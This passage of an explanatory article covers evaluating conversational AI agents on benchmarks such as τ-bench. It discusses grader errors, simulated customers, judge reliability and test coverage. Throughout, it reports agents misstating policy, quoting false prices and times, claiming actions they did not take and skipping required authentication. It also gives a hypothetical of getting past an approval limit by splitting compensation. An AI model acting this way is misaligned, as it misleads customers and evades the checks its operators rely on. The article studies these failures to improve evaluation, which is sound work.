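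τ-bench's grader requires the database to match the expected one exactly, so an extra cancellation will almost certainly fail the trial, while an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged.

In a more informative experiment from the paper, a second model described each proposed change in plain language and asked the simulated customer to confirm it. With this step, the success rate of the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking rose from 58.0% to 68.7% on a corrected set of airline tasks. The confirmation also gave the agent a chance to recover, because the customer could catch a mistake before it reached the database.

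### Ways the verdict can be wrong

An end-to-end test can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so the 53-point rise can't be attributed to the fixes alone.

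A task's instructions sometimes don't match its grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that in several of its tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. This mismatch is worse than random noise because it consistently favours less obedient agents.

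The expected answer can also be wrong. In one τ-bench airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on retail. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. Some told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two, and the grader accepted only one.

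Their corrections changed the ranking of the models as well as the scores:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, so a team choosing a model from the original scores would have picked a different one. Princeton HAL lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks.

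A test can also reject valid solutions that its author didn't foresee. Opus 4.5's policy loophole is the best-known case, but most are more mundane. One booking task accepted a reservation with no checked bags and rejected an equally valid one with three free bags. Cuadron and colleagues fixed it by listing both as acceptable, but that only helps with alternatives somebody has thought of. The telecom tasks accept any solution that passes their checks, but those checks can miss damage elsewhere that an exact database comparison would catch.

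A clean environment for each trial keeps out leftovers such as the version history that Claude read, but trials that run at the same time may still share a machine. If that machine runs out of memory, several trials may fail together, and the agent will look less reliable than it is.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders. It also says that if a strong model fails every one of many trials, the task is probably broken. Both checks catch tests that are impossible to pass. A team can catch tests that are too easy by running an agent that does nothing, which would expose the problem with the thirty-hour booking.

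### How closely simulated customers resemble people

The simulated customer is a language model and makes mistakes of its own. Human reviewers for τ²-Bench found customer errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations. In 13 of them, the error prevented the agent from completing the task. In our example, this would happen if the simulated customer asked to cancel R2 instead of R1. In telecom, where the tools restrict what the customer can do, reviewers found errors in 8 of 50 conversations, and in 3 of them the error prevented the agent from completing the task.

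A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier for an agent to serve than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%.

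The simulated customers volunteered more information, complained less and wrote longer messages than real people did. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% of GPT-4o's were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. A real customer might write "need to cancel my trip" and leave the agent to work out which one. When the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the people they had studied, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

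The human participants were also playing a role, so they aren't a perfect standard. A participant who forgot one of the customer's requests could make the agent fail, which would exaggerate the gap. The participants also often disagreed with the grader. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and about a third of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the participants' mistakes, because they couldn't see the database, but passing the test doesn't guarantee a satisfied customer.

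Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They also recruited people to do 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the gap between simulated and real success rates was larger for some groups of tasks, in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

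Some of the discrepancy on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They based the difficulty levels on five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A test suite whose only customer is polite and speaks Standard American English can't reveal a difference like this.

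Simulated customers are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the versions rank in the same order. An airline could use its own support staff for this, but it would need real customers to find out how the agent handles impatience and confusion.

### What a changed score can tell a team

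Suppose the airline agent's score falls from 84% to 78% on 50 tasks. That is a net loss of three tasks, but the agent may have started failing five tasks and started passing two others. The score doesn't show which tasks changed, or whether the cause was the model, the prompt, a tool, the simulated customer or ordinary variation between runs.

The harness alone can change a score by about seven percentage points. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to OpenAI's figures, but at about 81% with the harness Anthropic used. A team that wants to measure the effect of a new prompt therefore has to keep the rest of the setup the same, including the model that plays the customer.

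Reading the failed traces helps, but the step where a failure becomes visible is often not the step that caused it. *From Anomalies to Failures* reports 391 labelled errors and 125 failures across three benchmarks, or about three errors per failure. The two categories of error it lists, planning and the use of evidence, accounted for 19.7% and 18.4%, so neither explains most of what went wrong.

Another way to find the cause is to remove part of the task and run it again. τ²-Bench removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. Compared with this version, success in the normal test was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini, so much of the difficulty lay in working with the customer. The airline team could similarly put every fact about the cancellation in the first message. If the agent still fails, the cause isn't trouble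 gathering information.

A test becomes saturated as its scores approach 100%, and teams learn less from it about improvement. The telecom tasks went from hard to almost solved in under a year, so they can no longer separate the best models. The remaining failures are also more likely to come from errors in the test. The best retail score, 91.9%, is just below the 92% ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues attributed to errors in the answer key. AnotherWrapper links its retail scores to the 2024 version of the benchmark, and Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, notes that Sierra no longer updates those tasks.

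Saturation can also hide progress. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built tests for agents, which showed the improvement. A saturated test can still show when a change breaks something, because a drop from nearly 100% is easy to see.

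## Failures that each kind of test misses

An end-to-end test can pass an airline agent that cancels the right booking without asking the customer first. This is a corrupt success, in which the agent reaches the right outcome but breaks a rule it had to follow. Behavioural tests can miss the opposite failure, where an agent asks, checks and verifies correctly in every short scenario but still fails to finish a customer's job. Researchers have measured corrupt successes more thoroughly than these unfinished jobs.

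### Corrupt successes in τ-bench

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-graded τ-bench runs by three models: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Each model attempted every airline and retail task four times. On top of the benchmark's own score, the new grading added four consistency checks:

- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the written policy. Cancelling before the customer says yes fails this check.
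- Policy faithfulness compares the agent's statements about the policy with the policy itself. Kimi failed it by inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation.
- Execution consistency compares what the agent claims to have done with its tool calls. "I've cancelled R1" fails if the agent never called `cancel_reservation`.
- Data faithfulness compares the prices, dates and other details in the agent's messages with the tool results.

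The agent also had to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions. GPT-5 judged all six points using the transcript, the policy and the task's expected result. A success no longer counted if the agent failed any of the six.

The table also gives pass^4, the chance that all four trials of a task succeed.

| Model and domain | Success rate | With the six checks | pass^4 | With the six checks |
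|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. On retail, Mistral had been ahead of Kimi but fell behind it. Pass^4 drops more steeply partly because one violation in four trials disqualifies a task.

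Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. In one, Mistral guessed the price of an upgrade without looking it up, and the customer agreed to pay $69 but was charged $209. The run still earned full marks because the task required the upgrade. In another, Kimi read a departure time of 23:00 and told the customer 5 pm. In a third, GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and saw that her membership was "regular", but still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a person. This run passed because the task expected no change to the database and GPT-5 made none.

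Telling people something false about the policy or the data accounted for 35% of GPT-5's errors, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A behavioural test that checks only tool calls would miss most of these errors too, so catching them requires checking the agent's messages against the policy and the tool results.

The six checks treat every violation as equally serious, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. When Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed and left out the exception for cabin upgrades, the run no longer counted as a success, and the run with the $209 charge was treated the same way.

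### How reliable is the judge?

The hand analysis confirmed 124 of the 131 flagged corrupt successes, or 95%. The false alarms included a run in which the judge misread the agent's refusal as an approval. They appear to have little effect on the scores. GPT-5 had two, and counting them as successes would raise its airline score from 44% to 45%.

That 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were reading runs that the judge had already marked as corrupt. They also weren't entirely consistent. In two runs of the same task, the customer asks to add insurance after booking. The reviewers accepted GPT-5's refusal as correct, but when Mistral said that customers can add insurance only when they book, they counted it as a misstatement of the policy. Mistral had also offered a cancellation and a $100 certificate that the policy didn't allow, so its run was corrupt either way. Nobody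 reviewed the roughly 165 successes that the judge had cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown.

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 τ²-bench runs without seeing any automatic score. Even after a meeting to align their criteria, they agreed in only 74% of runs on whether the agent had complied with the policy. Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people with the same policy document disagree this often, a judge model's verdict on compliance can't be very certain either.

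Im then compared judges with the agreed labels. Eleven of the runs contained a forbidden write, a database change the agent should not have made. The last column counts runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

| Judge, reading the full transcript | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
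| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The weaker judge passed almost everything, with or without the policy. When given the policy, the stronger judge became so strict that it failed most of the good runs. Cao and colleagues also gave a strong model the policy, so their results may include more false alarms than the hand analysis found. But the comparison isn't exact, because Im's annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state and overlook missteps that the agent corrected. A judge checking for broken procedures would be right, by its own standard, to fail some of those runs.

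Judges do much better with narrow questions. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) answered specific rubric items and agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions (kappa 0.90). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on checks such as whether a coding agent had exhausted its resources. Agreement was much weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because the judge had to track every action through a long log.

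Percentage agreement can also mislead when one verdict is far more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a judge on whether tool results supported an agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but the check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. Two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09.

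These results favour asking a judge about the confirmation rule alone rather than the whole policy. The judge's input also has to include the evidence. In one of Im's experiments, a model reviewed the agent's proposed changes before they went through, and it rejected a valid order change five times because the order's status was missing from its input. The software had cut the tool result at 800 characters, and the status was at character 950.

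### Serious violations and trivial ones

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a higher rate of violations with AgentPex, a tool developed at Microsoft. AgentPex uses a language model to turn the explicit instructions in the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions into separate rules. For an airline trace, it produced 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its actions. Judge models then check the trace against these rules and a plan that AgentPex generates for the task.

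Of 140 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58 had a perfect score. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58 (83%).

Violations of one rule account for most of this. The policy forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude did so 449 times, out of 723 violations in all, and in 128 of the 140 traces. Only 82 traces fell short of a perfect score, so at least 46 of the 128 had perfect scores. Those are among the 48 traces behind the 83% figure. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 contain any other violation.

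Claude broke the rule against sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call. But a customer who has already agreed to a cancellation isn't harmed if "I'll cancel that now" arrives with the tool call. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did, which probably reflects how each model formats its messages more than how carefully it follows policy.

Some of the other findings are also minor. In one trace, AgentPex penalised Claude for telling a customer that her itinerary now made more sense, which counted as a subjective comment. It also penalised Claude for not re-reading the database after two cancellations, a step that came from AgentPex's own plan. But it also found seven cases where o4-mini skipped required authentication before changing an account. An airline would want to know about all seven, and an overall violation rate would not distinguish them from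 the minor findings.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 violations by hand and found no false alarms. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a judge that was wrong 20% of the time would still get all 13 right about once in 18 tries.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts how often an agent changed the database without first making a lookup that a fixed set of rules required, rather than relying on a judge's verdict for each run. In runs that passed, the baseline agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes. An earlier study of the airline tasks, which Im cites, put the share of such hidden violations at 8 to 17%, so the share depends on the rules and the agent.

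A second end-to-end test can expose a missing lookup. Suppose the agent cancels a booking without reading the booking time. It passes the task in which the customer booked twenty hours ago but fails the one in which she booked thirty hours ago. A missing confirmation is harder to detect, because skipping it doesn't affect the database if the simulated customer would have said yes. An end-to-end test could reveal it only with a customer who changes her mind when asked to confirm, and most test suites don't include one.

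Newer models still break rules while completing tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. The share of these corrupt successes rose from 11% on the lightest tasks to 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 81.6%, and broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed.

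*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports still higher figures for τ³-bench, with at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These counts include runs that failed the task, so they don't measure corrupt success.

### How much comes from flaws in the benchmark

When a benchmark's policy is ambiguous, it can be unclear whether an agent violated it. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the policy supports more than one answer for seven of 50 airline tasks. For example, it forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a higher cabin, where flight changes are permitted. It doesn't specify whether the agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flights. τ³-bench later revised all seven tasks. Two of them depend on this gap, and the revision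 allows the workaround in one and refuses it in the other, without changing the policy.

The models succeeded on 37% of the ambiguous tasks and 51% of the rest. Removing the ambiguous tasks raises the overall score of GPT-5, the strongest model, from 60.0% to 64.5%, and raises the other two models' scores by less than a point each.

Ambiguous tasks can't explain most of the corrupt successes. The three models passed only 31 of their 84 trials on the seven ambiguous tasks. The models, the number of trials and the success rates match those in *Beyond Task Completion*, so these are probably the same runs. If so, at most 31 of the 131 corrupt airline successes came from ambiguous tasks, and at least 100 came from tasks where Cao found no such ambiguity affecting the result.

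The simulated customer caused a few others. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the customer a new booking at an accurate price. She accepted, but her message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed because the database had not changed, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking she asked for. The judge recorded a broken promise, but the fault was in the simulator. The agent did make a mistake of its own in the same run when it tried to transfer her to a person after she had explicitly refused.

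Allowing for these flaws, a quarter or more of a strong model's successes will probably break some rule when the policy is complicated. GPT-5's 27% and the 28% in *BABA-Bench* come from different tasks and graders. The 83% from AgentPex mostly reflects how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined text with a tool call. A team deciding whether to ship an agent should count the violations it would act on and list them by rule.

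### When the parts pass and the task fails

The opposite case is harder to document because few studies run both short behavioural tests and whole tasks on the same conversational agent. The closest evidence comes from technical work that divides naturally into stages.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested agents on single stages of an analysis and then on the whole analysis, with three trials each. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison when given correct inputs, but no agent passed that stage in any trial of the full pipeline. The comparison depended on the output of every earlier stage, and some of those stages had also failed, including ones that the agents usually passed in isolation.

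In *Imaging-101* (2026), agents wrote programs that reconstruct images from scientific measurements. The benchmark tested the agent's plan and individual functions separately from the finished program. Claude Opus 4.6 got both the plan and the functions right on seven tasks, but still failed two of them end to end. On another 22 tasks, its plan was correct but its functions failed their tests, and it still completed eight of those tasks. In the full task, it could run the program, see the errors and fix them.

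Agents can pass most individual checks yet rarely pass every check in a run. *FACET* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, found that 89.4% of individual checks passed but only 20.9% of runs passed all their checks. A run with fourteen independent checks, each with an 89.4% chance of passing, would pass them all about as often. These checks examine what the agent produced, so they aren't behavioural tests, but the same arithmetic applies to any long list of requirements. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that accuracy on single function calls doesn't predict success on tasks with several turns.

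A run can break a rule even when each step is permitted. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes four ways this can happen, including a total that exceeds a limit although no single action does. If the airline required a supervisor's approval for compensation above $150, an agent could issue two $100 certificates to the same customer, pass a check on each one, and still evade the rule. To catch this, a check has to add up the certificates across the whole trace. The paper defines the problem and proposes a way to detect it, but doesn't establish how common the problem is.

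Im's study has the most direct evidence for customer service. One of its graders checked only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise. This resembles a behavioural test that checks whether the agent called `cancel_reservation`. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent wrongly made or withheld a change, and this grader missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change when one was due, but its content or timing was wrong. Comparing the final database with the expected one caught 40 of the 53.

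Compliance scores are also a weak guide to whether the task succeeded. AgentPex's score for output rules averaged 56.9 on failed τ²-bench traces and 70.2 on successful ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. A cutoff of 65 caught only 48% of the failures. A randomly chosen failed trace scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

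Short tests can miss improvement as well as failure. For example, Qodo's single-attempt coding tests missed improvements in Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports this one company's experience without figures, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

A failed end-to-end run can mislead evaluators about which behaviour failed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested security agents on tasks in which they had to reuse something they had obtained earlier. Checkpoints along the way showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly failed to obtain it, but the end-to-end results made the model look bad at reusing it.

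### What a second suite adds

Each kind of test misses faults that the other can find, so teams often run both. How much this helps depends on how many faults both suites find. For example, if an agent has 100 faults and one suite finds 60 of them while the other finds 50, the two together could find anywhere from 60 to 100.

| Overlap between the suites | Found by both | Found by at least one | Missed |
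|---|---|---|---|
| The second suite finds only faults the first also finds | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| The suites detect faults independently | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| The overlap is as small as possible | 10 | 100 | 0 |

In each case, the total is 60 + 50 minus the number of faults that both suites find. If detection is independent, the second suite, which finds half of all faults, also finds half of the 60 that the first suite finds, so the overlap is 30. The smallest possible overlap is 10, because the two suites make 110 detections among only 100 faults.

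The same second suite can therefore add 0, 20 or 40 faults, depending on how much it overlaps with the first, and its detection rate alone isn't enough to determine which. A small second suite that finds 15 faults the first one misses is more useful than a large one that finds 50 faults the first one already catches.

A second grading method can add little. In Im's 2,160 runs, a grader that compared the final database with the expected one and checked the required actions failed 1,007. The GPT-4.1-mini judge failed 95, only 17 of which the first grader had passed. By contrast, the six checks in *Beyond Task Completion* rejected 131 of just under 300 airline successes. The judge there was a stronger model, had the policy and the expected result, and looked for specific violations that the database can't show.

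### Estimating how many faults remain

A team can try to estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between those that each kind of test finds. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Let the first suite find *a* faults, the second find *b*, and both find *m*, out of an unknown total *N*. If detection is independent, the second suite should find the same share of the first suite's faults as it finds of all faults:

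*m* / *a* = *b* / *N*, so *N* = *ab* / *m*

If the two kinds of test find 60 and 50 faults, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The team has found 80 different faults, so about 20 remain to be found.

The estimate is too low if both suites miss the same hard faults. Suppose 50 of the 100 faults are easy to find and 50 are hard. The first suite finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which is 45 + 15 = 60. The second finds 80% and 20%, which is 40 + 10 = 50. These totals are the same as before, but even if the suites are independent within each group, the overlap is now 36 easy faults and 3 hard ones. The estimate falls to 60 × 50 / 39, or about 77. The two suites have found 71 different faults, so the team would conclude that about 6 remain, when the true number is 29.

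The estimate leaves out faults that neither suite can find. Suppose the test database stores every time in one time zone, while the live system stores some bookings in another. The agent may then misapply the 24-hour rule in production, and no test against that database will reveal the fault.

The estimate can also be too high. Behavioural and end-to-end tests detect partly different faults, and a database comparison can't detect a missing confirmation however many runs it grades. This difference reduces the overlap even when few faults remain undetected. For an agent with 100 faults, an overlap of 15 would give an estimate of 200. False alarms also raise the estimate, since a false alarm from one grader adds to *a* or *b* and usually not to *m*. Im's figures give an estimate of 1,007 × 95 / 78, or about 1,226 faulty runs, but it is hard to trust because the database comparison failed 9 of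 the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

Capture-recapture is more useful for two similar searches, such as two people independently reading the same hundred traces and listing the faults they find. Both readers will tend to miss the same subtle faults, so the team can usually treat the estimated total as a minimum if it has removed false alarms and agreed on which reports describe the same fault. If the team instead puts faults into the agent on purpose, known as seeded faults, it knows how many there are and doesn't need to estimate the number.

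### The Swiss cheese argument

Anthropic compares evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer of protection has holes and a failure gets through only where the holes line up. According to Anthropic, no single method catches everything, but when a team combines several, one catches what another has missed. These methods include automated tests, production monitoring and human review.

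The evidence above strongly supports the first half of this claim. The second half holds only to the extent that the layers miss different failures. Suppose each of three layers misses 30% of failures. If they miss failures independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, get through all three. Now suppose that no layer can detect a tenth of all failures, the same tenth for each, and that the layers' remaining misses are independent. Each layer still misses 30%, but about 11% of failures get through all three, four times as many. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring that below 10%.

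Im's four judges, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 each with and without the policy, passed between 9 and 11 of the 11 forbidden writes. A team could run all four as separate layers and catch only two, or a few more if the judges caught different ones. The simple rule about whether a change was due caught all 11, but only because Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the task called for no change and the agent made one. A better reason than the score to add the rule as a layer is that it uses information the judges lacked, namely whether the task called for a change.

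Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, propose a testing pyramid with five layers, from ordinary software tests to business outcomes, and match each layer to the failures it should catch. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but the paper doesn't measure how often different layers miss the same failures.

For the airline agent, behavioural and end-to-end tests could easily miss the same failures. If one person writes both suites and reads the confirmation rule as excluding cancellations, neither suite will test whether the agent confirms before cancelling. If both suites use the same test database, neither will catch failures that occur only in time zones missing from it. If the same judge model grades both, it will make the same mistakes in both. Using a second author, copying some records from the live system and replacing one of the judges with a code check would each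 remove one of these shared gaps without adding another layer of tests.

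## Measuring what a suite covers

A gap that two suites share won't appear in their results, because a test that nobody wrote can't fail. Teams look for such gaps by measuring coverage. They list the things the tests should exercise, then count how many of them at least one test did exercise:

coverage = items that at least one test exercised ÷ items on the list

Suppose the airline's suite contains only cancellation tests, in which the agent calls `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details` and `cancel_reservation`. The agent has fourteen tools, so the suite covers 3/14 of them, or 21%. The figure would be different if the team measured the same suite against another kind of list, and it has at least seven kinds to choose from.

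| What the list contains | An item for an airline agent | A test exercises it when |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The branch that retries after a timeout | The test runs that branch |
| Tools | `update_reservation_flights` | The agent calls the tool |
| Permissions and hand-offs between agents | The agent that answers questions may not change seats | Something tempts that agent to change a seat |
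| Paths | Read a reservation, cancel it, book another | A trial follows that sequence |
| States | A reservation with one leg already flown | A trial reaches that state |
| Policy rules | Transfer the case if the customer has flown any part of the trip | The situation arises in a trial |
| Kinds of user request | A request the agent should refuse | A customer makes such a request |

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business records, uses several kinds of list, including the last one. Its 555 tasks include simple workflows, ambiguous requests, requests that the policy forbids, adversarial requests, and cases where the agent could damage a record it should leave alone.

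The level of detail matters as much as the kind of list. The airline allows cancellation on any of four grounds, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours. A single test of a twenty-hour-old booking gives 100% coverage if the list treats eligibility as one rule, but 25% if it lists the four grounds separately.

### Thirteen items in a small airline workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, apply the formula to workflows in which several agents pass a conversation between them. Their main example is a different airline system from the one used so far, taken from OpenAI's public sample code. A triage agent receives the customer and hands the conversation to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. Each of those two can hand the customer back. A program reads the code and lists thirteen items, which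 the paper calls obligations:

| Kind of item | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | The seat-booking agent takes part |
| Allowed tool links | 2 | The seat-booking agent calls `update_seat` |
| Forbidden tool links | 4 | The question-answering agent must not call `update_seat` |
| Hand-offs | 4 | The triage agent passes the customer to the seat-booking agent |

Two ordinary requests, one to change a seat and one about baggage, could cover nine of the thirteen if both specialists hand the customer back afterwards. The other four are the forbidden links, which ordinary requests don't test. If a customer asks about baggage and the question-answering agent doesn't change her seat, that isn't evidence that the restriction works, because the agent had no reason to change it. Under the definition, a forbidden link counts as covered only if there is explicit evidence, such as a refusal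 or a call that the harness blocked. The test therefore has to give the agent a reason to use the forbidden link, for instance by asking the triage agent for something that it could do fastest by changing the seat itself.

A language model writes a customer message for each item without naming the tool or agent involved. The test software runs the message and checks the trace for the expected event. If the event is missing, the model receives the result and writes another message, up to five times. In one workflow, the item was a hand-off to a Spanish-speaking assistant. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish, and the general assistant answered them itself. The hand-off happened only when the fourth message asked for a Spanish reply or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. An item can therefore be uncovered because the test is weak or because the agent has a fault,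 and somebody has to read the trace to find out which.

Across ten workflows, the program listed 403 items: 49 agents, 65 allowed tool links, 248 forbidden links and 41 hand-offs. The generated tests exercised 45 of the 65 allowed links (69%) and 31 of the 41 hand-offs (76%). The paper's abstract reports 54 of 75 allowed links (72%) and 36 of 48 hand-offs (75%), but only the smaller totals add up to 403.

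Eleven of the 20 allowed links that the tests missed came from one investment workflow. Many of these were hand-offs that the program had listed as tools but the test software couldn't call. No test could have covered them, so the coverage figure understates how well the tests did. A team should remove items that can't be tested from its list before setting a target.

The 248 probes of forbidden links led to 23 attempted violations (9%), counting only calls by the intended agent to the intended tool. The true number is at least slightly higher. The paper reports no violations in the airline workflow's four probes, but one of them, aimed at the seat-booking agent, led the triage agent to attempt a lookup that it was also forbidden to make. The 225 probes without a counted violation are weak evidence of safety, because each workflow ran only once, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the agents and writing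 the messages.

Forbidden links also make up most of the total, at 248 of 403 items. One workflow has twelve agents and twelve tools, with each tool belonging to one agent, so it has 12 allowed links and 132 forbidden ones. That workflow accounts for more than half of the forbidden links and took almost half of the eleven hours of testing. Its violation rate was 5%, compared with 15% for the other nine workflows combined. A single coverage figure for all items would mostly describe forbidden links, so it makes more sense to report each kind of item separately.

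This kind of list suits systems with many agents and fixed permissions, but it is a poor fit for the airline agent in the earlier sections. That system has one agent, which may use all fourteen tools, so the list would have fifteen items and no forbidden links. The paper's formula counts an empty list of forbidden links as fully covered. A suite could therefore score 100% by getting the agent to call each tool once, without checking whether the customer had agreed to a cancellation. A list of permissions can't express the airline's restrictions because they depend on the circumstances.

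### Covering written rules

Rules with conditions need a different kind of list. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) rewrite an agent's written instructions as sentences of the form "When this situation arises, the agent shall do that." A trial covers a rule if the situation arises. It then passes the rule if the agent does what the rule requires and fails it otherwise.

For the airline, one such sentence would be "When a customer who has already flown part of the trip asks to cancel, the agent shall transfer the case to a person." A trial covers this rule only if the customer has flown part of the trip and asks to cancel. If the agent wrongly cancels the booking, the trial still covers the rule but fails it. Recording coverage and compliance separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that the agent obeyed every rule the suite covers.

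Tan and colleagues measured the share of these rules covered by runs on SkillsBench, a public benchmark for agents with written skills. Across five combinations of agent and model, the average was between 39% and 46%, so the runs left more than half of the written instructions untested, although the agents had them available. For example, a task may need only the part of a document-handling skill that extracts text, and its result then provides no evidence about the rest of the skill.

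A language model proposed the list of rules, and people corrected it by deleting background remarks, merging duplicates and splitting compound rules. A model also judged whether each trace covered each rule. It agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample, and on 82% when it also had to decide between pass and fail. An error of this size matters little when measured coverage is 40%, but it could affect whether a suite appears to meet a target of 95%.

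Deciding what counts as a rule is difficult. AgentPex produced 104 rules for one airline trace, some about minor matters such as message format. A suite could cover most of those rules and still miss the one about partly flown trips. It makes sense to mark the rules whose violation would cost money or harm a customer, and to report coverage of those first.

### Coverage of the harness code

Code coverage also applies to agents, because the harness is ordinary software. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take, so a test in which the booking system always responds covers only one side of "if the call times out, retry".

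Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured line and branch coverage in ten open-source agents, each with more than 10,000 GitHub stars. They concentrated on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and determines what to run. This code makes up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches on average. The developers' tests covered 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches.

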